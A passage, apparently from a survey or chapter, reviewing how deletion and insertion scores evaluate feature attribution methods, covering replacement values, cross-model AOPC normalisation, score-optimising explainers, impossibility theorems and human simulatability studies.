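The replacement value seems to matter much less in a study by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They compared 14 explainers on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. In most-relevant-first deletion on ImageNet, scores using the average color correlated at 0.87 with scores using blurring and 0.85 with scores using random values. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54. The researchers concluded that different replacements mostly give redundant information, and recommended choosing a suitable one in advance.

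Picard and colleagues examined whether the explainers stay in the same order, whereas Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlation across images for each explainer, then averaged over explainers. A high correlation means that the same images get high scores with both replacements, perhaps because the network was confident about them. The explainers' order could still change. Gevaert and colleagues also deleted at most 15% of the pixels, which kept the altered images closer to the originals.

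In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues put deletion measures through three reliability checks and judged one of them, AOPC, unreliable. The scores depended heavily on the removal order and on whether removed features were replaced with zero or random noise. Measures meant to capture an explanation's accuracy also correlated poorly with one another. Gevaert and colleagues extended this study to a larger set of measures and again found poor agreement.

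The size of the deleted unit also matters. Deleting a single pixel removes little information if its neighbors are intact, so some tests delete larger patches or segments that follow the contours of the image. Deleting larger units can change the order of removal. Suppose one segment has four pixels with weights of 8, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four pixels with a weight of 3 each. A test on single pixels deletes the pixel with weight 8 first, but a test that ranks segments by average weight deletes the second segment first, because its average is 3 and the first segment's is 2.

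In an ImageNet example, Gevaert and colleagues compared GradCAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks that produces fine-grained ones. GradCAM did better on most measures but clearly worse when they deleted whole segments, so a coarse heatmap does not necessarily benefit from coarse deletion. Scores from deleting pixels and from deleting segments agreed better on small images, where a segment contains only a few pixels.

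Results also differed between datasets. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT and takes more compute. By most measures, it did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images, but there was little difference on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits.

### Other networks, datasets and removal orders

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues directly tested whether explainers keep the same ranking when the network, dataset or order of pixel removal changes. They compared eight explainers on 13 combinations of network and dataset, using six convolutional designs and images of objects, dishes, scenes and landscapes seen from above. Each combination was tested twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant first, which made 26 cases. They ranked the explainers in each case and counted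 two rankings as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

| What changed | Strongly correlated rankings |
| --- | --- |
| The network | 2 of 18 comparisons |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

LRP was the worst explainer for one network on ImageNet when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but it did much better for two other networks. Guided backpropagation did very well for a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but was third from last for another VGG-19 on photographs of food. ROAD, a filling method designed to make rankings agree between removal orders, produced no strong correlations between those rankings in the four cases that Duan and colleagues tried.

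The threshold of 0.8 is strict with only eight explainers. If one explainer drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation is already 0.76, so a single explainer's move can put it below the threshold. A change between networks is not necessarily a flaw in the test, because an explainer may suit one design better than another. Disagreement between removal orders is harder to explain this way, because the network and the explanations are the same. However, the two orders emphasise opposite ends of the pixel ranking, and an explainer could identify the most relevant pixels well and sort the rest badly.

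Rankings of explainers were much more stable during one network's training than across networks. Duan and colleagues ranked the explainers for one network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data, and the ranking barely changed after the first 100. This suggests that the differences between networks come from more than random noise in the test.

Their remedy is to combine all 26 rankings into one score, based on how often each explainer beats each of the others. Gradient × input scored highest (2.32), followed by integrated gradients (2.07), and deconvolution scored lowest (−3.97). The score shows which explainers tend to win, but a developer usually has one model to explain, and the overall winner may do badly on it. The score also depends on which cases are included, and 5 of the 13 combinations used aerial images.

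### Starting confidence

The model's output for the intact input affects a deletion test's score regardless of the explanation, because the deletion curve starts at that output. Suppose the output falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0 for one input as features are deleted, and from 0.2 to 0 for another. The areas under the curves are 0.4 and 0.1. The less confident prediction then has the better explanation by RISE's deletion score, where lower is better, but the worse one by AOPC, where higher is better.

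This effect was strong in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026), which used one fixed detector and 300 detections from each of two collections of driving videos, PIE and JAAD. The main explainer was D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors. The tested output was the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its current box and the original one.

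The area under the deletion curve tended to be larger when the detector's starting output was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for D-RISE. The correlation was 0.74 for EigenCAM, an explainer that needs only one run of the detector, so the effect is not specific to D-RISE. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the third of detections with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. In JAAD, the figures were 0.039 and 0.161. Given the correlation with starting output, these differences don't establish that explanations were worst for the pedestrians detected with the most confidence.

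Florez-Zela then compared the two collections within five groups of detections with similar starting outputs. In the middle three groups, D-RISE's area was still larger in PIE, by 0.034 to 0.048, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanations may therefore be less faithful on PIE, but the pedestrians in the two collections may also differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden. Dividing each curve by its starting output also controls for confidence, but it became unstable for weak detections, whose starting outputs were close to zero.

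Starting confidence matters less when a tester compares two explainers on the same input, because both curves start at the same point. D-RISE's average area was 0.112 on the 600 detections, compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM, and starting confidence cannot explain that gap. But D-RISE, like RISE, has an advantage because it blanks out pixels, as the test does.

### Comparing scores across models

Researchers sometimes use AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, found 11 studies at leading conferences that compare scores across models, and show with two formulas why this can mislead:

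f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

If every feature is 1, both models output 1, and the correct explanation weights are the coefficients. Removing the features of f₁ one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f₂, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but f₂'s gets a higher score because f₂ relies mostly on one feature.

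Interactions between features also change the range of possible scores. Edin and colleagues compared a model in which either of a pair of features is enough with one in which both are necessary. The best order of features scored 0.6 for the first model. For the second, the best order scored 0.925 and even the worst scored 0.65.

The same problem appeared in real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

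Their solution is to rescale the score between the lowest and highest possible values for each model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the four-word film review described earlier, the order that began with "funny" had an AOPC of 0.54, while the worst order had 0.26 and the best 0.59. The normalised score is (0.54 − 0.26)/(0.59 − 0.26), or 0.85. Finding the exact worst and best scores requires trying every order, which Edin and colleagues did for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds up orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. This took about a minute for a text of 100 words and 10 minutes for one of 512 tokens. One set of news articles needed a much wider search than the other datasets.

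Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explainers for a single model. On long Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between original and rescaled scores was 0.97 when ranking explainers. When ranking models, it was 0.87 if the most relevant words were deleted first and 0.47 if the least relevant were. Edin and colleagues therefore consider rescaling unnecessary for ranking explainers on a single model, though they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

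### Scores for explanations known to be right or wrong

When tests disagree, a researcher can learn more about which one is right by giving them explanations whose quality is already known. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did this with decision trees that read images pixel by pixel. The images contained circles, squares and crosses, on a black background in one dataset and on photographs of textures in the other. For each of 2,000 test images, the explanation listed the pixels the tree checked, weighted by how much each check helped to separate the training examples.

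The study used four measures. Region perturbation is AOPC computed on patches of pixels. Faithfulness correlation compares the total weight of a group of pixels with the change in output when the tester replaces them, and faithfulness estimate does the same for one region at a time. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change that the weights predict and the change that occurs, so a perfect score is 0.

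| Measure | Black background | Textured background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region perturbation | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a score of 1 on the first three measures and 0 on infidelity. They concluded that none of the measures is reliable enough for practical use. They thought the results were worse on textures because the altered images differed more from the training data.

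The results are weaker evidence against AOPC than they look. The formula that generates the labels never exceeds 0.92, so an average fall of 1 would require the average output after deletion to be negative. A perfect explanation of Edin and colleagues' f₁ also scores only 0.75. A region perturbation score of 0.22 could therefore be close to the best possible for these trees, but nobody calculated the limit. The explanations may also be imperfect by the test's standard. They list the right pixels, but they weight each pixel by how well its check separated the training examples, which is not the same as how much the pixel affects the output for one image.

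The other measures have a clearer upper limit, and the large drop in faithfulness correlation between backgrounds is a more serious warning. The cause of the drop is uncertain because the two datasets also produced different trees. A tree uses individual pixels, so it cannot be affected by the unnatural look of a hole the way a convolutional network might be.

A test that gives a correct explanation a low score may still rank it above a worse one, and comparing explainers requires only the ranking. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) examined this on 13 tabular datasets in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turned the output of four explainers into curves that show each feature's effect, and damaged the curves by adding increasing amounts of noise or shuffling their values. They counted how often each measure ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one; chance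 would give 50%.

Faithfulness correlation was right 98.0% of the time on average. Infidelity was right 96.2% of the time when the noise was strongest, but only 34.7% of the time when the values were shuffled, so it usually scored the shuffled explanation higher. Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity mainly tests the sizes of the weights, which shuffling preserves. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated the weights are rather than faithfulness, were right only 32.4% and 34.6% of the time. Benchmarks often report them beside faithfulness measures.

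These results are consistent with the poor score that faithfulness correlation gave the decision trees on textured images, because the metric's ranking could be reliable even when its values are hard to interpret. The results also don't apply directly to deletion curves, which Selbæk and Hammer did not test. Their data were tabular, so many of the problems with holes in photographs did not arise.

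### What a careful test should report

A reader can judge a deletion test only if the researchers report the settings that could have changed its result:

- **The deletion procedure.** This covers the replacement value, the size of each step, the removal order and the largest share removed. Florez-Zela's paper gives that share as 0.5 in the text and 0.3 in its table of settings, which would produce different curves.
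- **Results with other settings.** The researchers should show the ranking of explainers under several replacement values and both removal orders. They should also say whether any explainer creates its weights with the same replacement as the test.
- **Reference points.** These include the score of a random ranking and the model's output for a completely replaced input. A comparison between models also needs the lowest and highest possible scores for each.
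- **Starting outputs.** If the test compares groups of inputs, the groups should have similar starting outputs.
- **Differences on individual inputs.** An average can hide the fact that the winner is better on only slightly more than half of them.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing the measures with a small pilot study. In their example, they ran all the candidates on 64 ImageNet images and calculated Krippendorff's α for each, which is 1 if a measure ranks the explainers identically on every image and about 0 if its rankings are random. They discarded measures below 0.3 and kept only one from each group that gave nearly the same scores. They then compared each explainer with random weights on the same images, using a paired statistical test, and examined the best ones in more detail.

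The pilot study selects consistent measures, but a measure can be consistently wrong, as complexity and sparseness were. A developer can check for this by adding damaged copies of an explanation to the pilot, as Selbæk and Hammer did. If a measure does not usually rank the original above the damaged copies, the developer should not use it to choose an explainer for that model.

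## What a deletion score rewards, shown mathematically

Repeating a deletion test with different settings can show that its results are unstable, but not which explanation would score best under fixed settings. Some researchers have answered that question with proofs. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, study what the feature ranking with the best possible score looks like.

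### Only the order counts

As the four-word review showed, a deletion score depends only on the order of the features, not on the sizes of their weights. Wang and Wang can therefore search the d! possible orders of d features for the best explanation.

Wang and Wang also prove that inserting features in one order is equivalent to deleting them in the reverse order. Deleting the k highest-ranked features leaves the same input as inserting all the others into an empty one. In the four-word review, deleting "excellent", "funny", "acting" and "today" in turn takes the output from 0.95 to 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Inserting the words from the lowest-ranked up gives the same five numbers in reverse, so the area under the curve is the same.

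RISE's insertion score restores the highest-ranked pixels first. This is equivalent to a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, but only if both tests use the same replacement value. RISE's two tests use different values. Picard and colleagues showed that the replacement value also determines which explainer finds the best order, even for a linear model.

### Finding the best order

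The best deletion order is easy to find if each feature adds a fixed amount to the output. The tester can repeatedly delete the feature whose removal lowers the output most. Wang and Wang note that this greedy method is optimal for such models but can fail when features interact.

Suppose a model starts at 0.1, adds 0.6 if a review contains "good" or "great", and adds 0.2 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words gets 0.9. The greedy method deletes "funny" first, because deleting only "good" or only "great" has no effect, and the outputs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. Deleting "good", "great" and "funny" in that order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. This order scores better because its total is smaller.

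Wang and Wang offer a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows. Their proof uses the travelling-salesman problem and sets the model's output after each deletion to the distance between two consecutive cities. This doesn't quite work, because a model's output depends only on the remaining features, and the proof would need it to depend also on the order in which the others were deleted.

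The theorem is still true. Suppose some pairs of features are linked, and the model outputs the number of links between remaining and deleted features. If we place the features in a line in the order they are deleted, the outputs during deletion add up to the total length of the links. Finding the order that minimizes this total is a known NP-hard problem, so pairwise interactions are enough to make the search hard.

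A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. Wang and Wang's search method, TRACE, divides an image into 49 square patches and starts with a random order. It repeatedly swaps two patches and keeps the swap if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some swaps that worsen the score, but less often as the search continues. The score is the total gap, over all deletion steps, between the curve for deleting the least relevant patches first and the curve for deleting the most relevant first.

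To check how close the search came to the best order, they used images with only 16 patches. For each number of deleted patches, they tried every possible set and kept the best, even if it did not include the best set of the previous size. No single order can beat this limit, and TRACE almost reached it. These are the results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 49 patches:

| Method | Score | Seconds |
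| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 10.28 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 5.2 |
| GradCAM | 16.24 | 0.005 |
| Greedy search, least damaging patch first | 27.09 | 0.7 |
| TRACE, 100 swaps tried | 28.42 | 4.1 |
| TRACE, 5,000 swaps tried | 31.69 | 200.6 |

GradCAM scored best among the eight ordinary explainers, but reached only about half of the possible score. Part of the gap arises because TRACE can raise the output above its starting value by deleting patches that count against the prediction.

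### What the best orders showed about the settings

Wang and Wang argue that studying a deletion test by running existing explainers through it is circular, since the test is supposed to judge those explainers. The conclusion also depends on which explainers are used, because the replacement value matters a great deal for the scattered pixels of a gradient map and much less for GradCAM's smooth map. Wang and Wang therefore compared settings using TRACE's deletion orders and a test that deletes patches at random.

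When they deleted the same share of an image at random, the output fell faster with small patches than with large ones. They attribute this to small holes making the image more unfamiliar to the network. Song and colleagues' retraining experiment supports this explanation, because removing scattered pixels took away less usable information than removing one rectangle of the same total size. Wang and Wang recommend deleting patches instead of pixels.

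**Replacement value.** With 49 patches, TRACE's score for ResNet-18 was between 31.69 and 33.84 for all three replacement values, and the eight ordinary explainers stayed in the same order. Wang and Wang conclude that the choice of value hardly matters for large patches. But in their results for AlexNet, an older classifier, RISE ranked fifth of the eight with one replacement value and first with another.

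The best order for deleting the most relevant patches first became noisy when the patches were small. Such an order can lower the network's output by breaking the image in ways that confuse the network, without removing the evidence for the class. An order that removes the least relevant patches first has to keep the output high, so confusing the network doesn't help. Wang and Wang prefer the least-relevant-first test, or the gap between the scores from the two tests.

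TRACE scored 31.69 on the probability test when it searched for the best order by probability, but only 24.98 when it searched by the network's raw score for the class, before conversion to a probability. A tester should therefore state which output the test measures.

### Building an explainer to maximise the score

If a deletion score measures the quality of an explanation, the best explanation is the one that maximises the score, and there seems to be no reason to use LIME or SHAP. Zhou and Shah (2022) take this argument seriously in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They also point out the reverse, that anyone can turn an explainer into a test by scoring other explanations on how close they are to its output. The explainer would then come first on its own test, which proves nothing about its quality.

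They built an explainer that uses beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every number of deleted words. On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, its comprehensiveness was 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.612 for SHAP. It also had the best sufficiency and was slightly faster than LIME. Hase and colleagues tried four search methods of their own on text classifiers. When each explainer had the same number of model runs, the only explainer that consistently beat a random search was one of these four.

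These searches start over for every input. Ra-NEM, the explainer in the October 2026 paper *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, instead trains a second network to produce weight maps for a classifier, which stays unchanged. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-weight pixels of an image and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. The second network is then adjusted to make the classifier's original prediction more probable. Because k varies, this in effect raises the whole insertion curve. The paper presents Ra-NEM as the first explainer to optimise these curves directly, but *Learn to Rank* had already described such an explainer in April 2026.

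The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Higher values are better. NEMt, an earlier method related to Ra-NEM, picks out important pixels without ranking them.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | NEMt | RISE | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.505 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
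| ViT | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.304 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.423 | 0.422 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM ranked first for three of the four classifiers but fifth of nine for VGG16. Once trained, it predicts the weights without testing them on the image, which the paper suggests is why it sometimes highlights the wrong area. RISE tests each image, but took about 13 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 0.004 seconds for Ra-NEM.

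### More faithful, or fitted to the test

The paper defends training on the score by citing Ra-NEM's results on other measures. Ra-NEM had to replace the smallest share of pixels to change the predicted class, 16.8% for ResNet50 compared with 24.2% for RISE. But this test also deletes pixels by setting them to zero, so it is weak evidence that the advantage extends beyond such tests. Ra-NEM's maps also changed the least when the image had small amounts of noise, and changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised. Both are good signs, but a stable map that depends on the classifier can still highlight the wrong pixels. The paper doesn't test Ra-NEM on a classifier whose relevant features are known.

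Zhou and Shah ran such a test on their own explainer. They randomised the labels of film reviews, planted words that revealed the new labels, and trained classifiers on the altered reviews. The table gives the share of planted words that each explainer ranked at the top, along with its comprehensiveness on the ordinary classifier for comparison.

| Test | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
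| Comprehensiveness | 0.740 | 0.682 | 0.612 | 0.327 |
| One planted word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| A planted sentence in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| A planted sentence in one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Common words and punctuation replaced | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Beam search clearly beat the other methods only when one class had a planted sentence and the other had none. Deleting that sentence turns the review into a normal example of the other class, so a deletion test finds exactly the right words. When both classes have planted text, deleting it leaves a review that belongs to neither class. In that case the gradient did slightly better than beam search, even though it has by far the worst comprehensiveness.

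Zhou and Shah conclude that their explainer is competitive and recommend it. They also added noise to its rankings to check whether it had exploited quirks of the model, and its scores fell only slightly faster than those of other explainers. The results support the claim that an explainer maximising a deletion score describes how the model responds to those deletions better than other explainers do. This is a narrower claim than "more faithful", because such an explainer isn't reliably better at finding the features that the model learned to use.

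*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score may be valid for the explainers that researchers first checked it on, but become invalid once people design explainers to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

A developer can also fit the model to the test. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. Their method works because texts with words missing look unlike ordinary ones, so a model can treat the two differently. A developer could use the same method to make a model look easy to explain.

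### Words that replace each other and words that need each other

Interactions between features make it unclear which explanation is best. For example, suppose two models score a review containing "good" and "great". One model outputs 1 (positive) if either word is present, and the other outputs 1 only if both are.

| Words left in the review | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
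| "good" and "great" | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one word leaves the output at 1 in the first model but lowers it to 0 in the second. An explainer that weights each word by the effect of deleting it therefore gives both words 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Neither pair of weights adds up to the output of 1. SHAP gives each word 0.5 in both models, which does add up, but these weights don't show whether the model needs only one of the words or both.

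The AOPC is 1/3 for the first model and 2/3 for the second, whichever word the tester deletes first, so the difference comes from the models, as in Edin and colleagues' comparison. The effect is stronger with more substitutes. If any one of ten words is enough for an output of 1, the output stays at 1 until the tester has deleted all ten, and a test that stops earlier measures no effect from any of them. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where a score based on deleting only the top word would probably be zero for every explanation.

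The two models also differ in how many relevant subsets they have. If both words are necessary, the smallest set that is enough for the output contains both "good" and "great". If either word is enough, there are two such sets, "good" alone and "great" alone, and an explainer that names both words has arguably given the most complete answer. In that case, a tester who chooses "good", "great" or both words as R will mark down the other two answers.

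### Two correct explanations of one review

Camburu and colleagues show that a feature's relevance to a prediction can be ambiguous even when anyone can read the model's rules. Their film-review model gives 0.7 to "The movie was good, it was actually nice" because its rule for "nice" comes before its rule for "good".

An additive explanation divides the 0.7 between the words. If "good" comes first, it adds 0.6 and "nice" adds 0.1. If "nice" comes first, it adds 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice". A selective explanation contains only "nice", which produces the 0.7 by itself.

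Both explanations are correct, because they have different aims, and Camburu and colleagues think that either may be preferable, depending on the use.

If R contains only "nice", the additive explanation has a precision of 1/2 at K = 2. If R contains both words, the selective explanation has a recall of 1/2. A deletion curve can't distinguish the two explanations, because both rank "nice" first. Comprehensiveness is higher for the explanation that names both words, since deleting both lowers the output by 0.7 and deleting only "nice" lowers it by 0.1. Sufficiency is 0 for both.

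For the review with "very", "good" and "nice", the deletion and insertion scores do not even have the same best order:

| Order | Outputs as the words are deleted | Outputs as the words are inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good, nice, very | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 |
| good, very, nice | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 |

Of all six orders, the one in the first row is best for deletion, and it is also SHAP's order. The one in the second row is best for insertion, and it puts the two words of the rule that fired at the top. So, at least for this review, choosing between the two scores also means choosing between an additive and a selective explanation.

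The same review violates an assumption behind Ra-NEM, that the best set of each size contains the best set one size smaller. Under this assumption, the Ra-NEM paper proves that the order with the best area also gives the best set of every size. But in the review, the best single word to keep is "nice", with an output of 0.7, while the best pair is "very" and "good", with 0.9, so no single ranking can give both. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic for many models, but argues that anyone who shows a single heatmap also makes it.

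Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices that the idea of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They argue that a tester has to justify these choices based on how the explanation will be used.

### What the weights cannot reveal

Some uses of an explanation need more than a ranking of features. For example, a person whose loan application failed might want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that weights from SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for such questions.

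Their theorem covers every explainer that is complete and linear. Complete means that the weights add up to the model's output minus its average output on the reference inputs. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the weight it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem also has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously near the input, and some reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
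- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Three loan models that use only income show why the weights fail. Income is on a scale where the applicant is at 5 and the reference value is 0. In each model, completeness requires income's weight to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0.

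| Model | Output at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | Weight of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 64 | 60 | 56 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 0 |

Models A and B give income the same weight, but earning more helps the applicant in A and hurts them in B. Models A and C respond identically to any income between 4 and 6, yet income's weight is 20 in one and 0 in the other. The weight depends on what happens at the reference value, which can be anything, but the applicant wants to know what happens near 5.

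A deletion test wouldn't catch this. Setting income to 0 lowers the output by 20 in A and B and doesn't change it in C, exactly as the weights predict. But the weights don't help answer the applicant's question.

The theorem does not apply if the tester knows that the model is simple. For example, if the model is linear, a weight of 20 over a distance of 5 means a slope of 4 everywhere. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for small enough changes. Finally, it is a worst-case result because it requires an answer that works for every possible model, and the networks people train might be easier cases.

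Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image collections, with ten trained networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They tested whether the weights could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

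They suggest answering such questions by running the model on many altered inputs. If the watermark has 10 pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which the model reacts to the watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, bring the argument closer to deletion scores. They look for the set of features S with the largest value of

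½ · [f(S) − f(all the other features)],

where f is the model's output when only the listed features are present. They observe that rankings with good insertion and deletion scores tend to do well on this objective too. They then consider explainers whose weights for the sum of two models are the sum of the weights for each, which include SHAP. With more than three features, there are always two sets that such weights can't reliably compare, in the sense that no rule based on them beats a coin flip in the worst case. Ten features can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and ten weights can't preserve that much information.

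Their own explainer for decision trees drops this additive property and maximises the objective directly. It had significantly better insertion and deletion scores than the alternatives but, like Ra-NEM, it was built to raise those scores.

Even a ranking that is perfect for one model may be wrong after the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, where "complete" here means that it orders every pair of features. Suppose two columns of a table are nearly identical, and equally accurate models rely on one or the other. A ranking that follows each model will change the order of the two columns from model to model, and one that never changes will be wrong for some models. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the pair unordered.

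## Whether a good score means a useful explanation

People often want an explanation so that they can tell what the model will do next, for example whether a slightly different input would get the same answer. Researchers can test this by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the model's output. They call a model simulatable if people can do so. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two versions of the test:

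- In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input.
- In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

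A good deletion score does not guarantee a useful explanation, even for a simple model. For the review "Nice film, acting was very good", SHAP's order of "good", "nice" and "very" has the best possible deletion score. Suppose a reader has to predict the output without the word "nice". SHAP gave "nice" a weight of 0.367, so the reader might subtract this from the original output of 0.9 and expect about 0.53. The model still outputs 0.9, because the rule for "very good" still applies. A reader who had seen only "very" and "good" highlighted would probably have predicted this correctly.

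### Five kinds of explanation, tested on students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weights for five features;
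- Anchor, a short rule that almost guarantees the prediction when it applies;
- a prototype, the stored example that the input most resembles;
- a decision boundary path, a series of small edits that ends in a different prediction;
- a composite of all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations followed by one with them. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well just by giving the correct label. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the students' accuracy.

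| | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without explanations (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways. Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped, so the evidence for these two gains is modest. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may have useful effects that the test missed. The prototype method is a classifier that explains its own predictions, so its gain is not evidence that it can explain an existing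 model well.

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for text (4.78) but improved accuracy on text by only one point. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for tables. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers, though they could not rule out a small relationship.

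In one failure, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The prediction became negative when several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary" and "rich" to "vibrant". Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" must be present, so it did not cover a review without that word. LIME gave its five words weights below 0.04, which suggested that changing them would have little effect. Only 7 of the students' 13 answers were correct.

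Hase and Bansal did not calculate deletion scores, but they point out that a deletion test fixes in advance how the model should react to one kind of change, whereas a person in a counterfactual test has to predict the model's reactions to a range of changes.

### Deletion scores compared with people's predictions

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) directly compared explanations' scores with their usefulness to people. They had 1,150 people, recruited online, study images with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predict its output for new images without heatmaps. Different people saw heatmaps from different explainers. This avoids a weakness of Hase and Bansal's design, in which the same people always answered first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have improved their answers.

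In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it identified leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The usefulness score divides the accuracy of people trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of people trained without them, so a score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. The control was a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the classifier.

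| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
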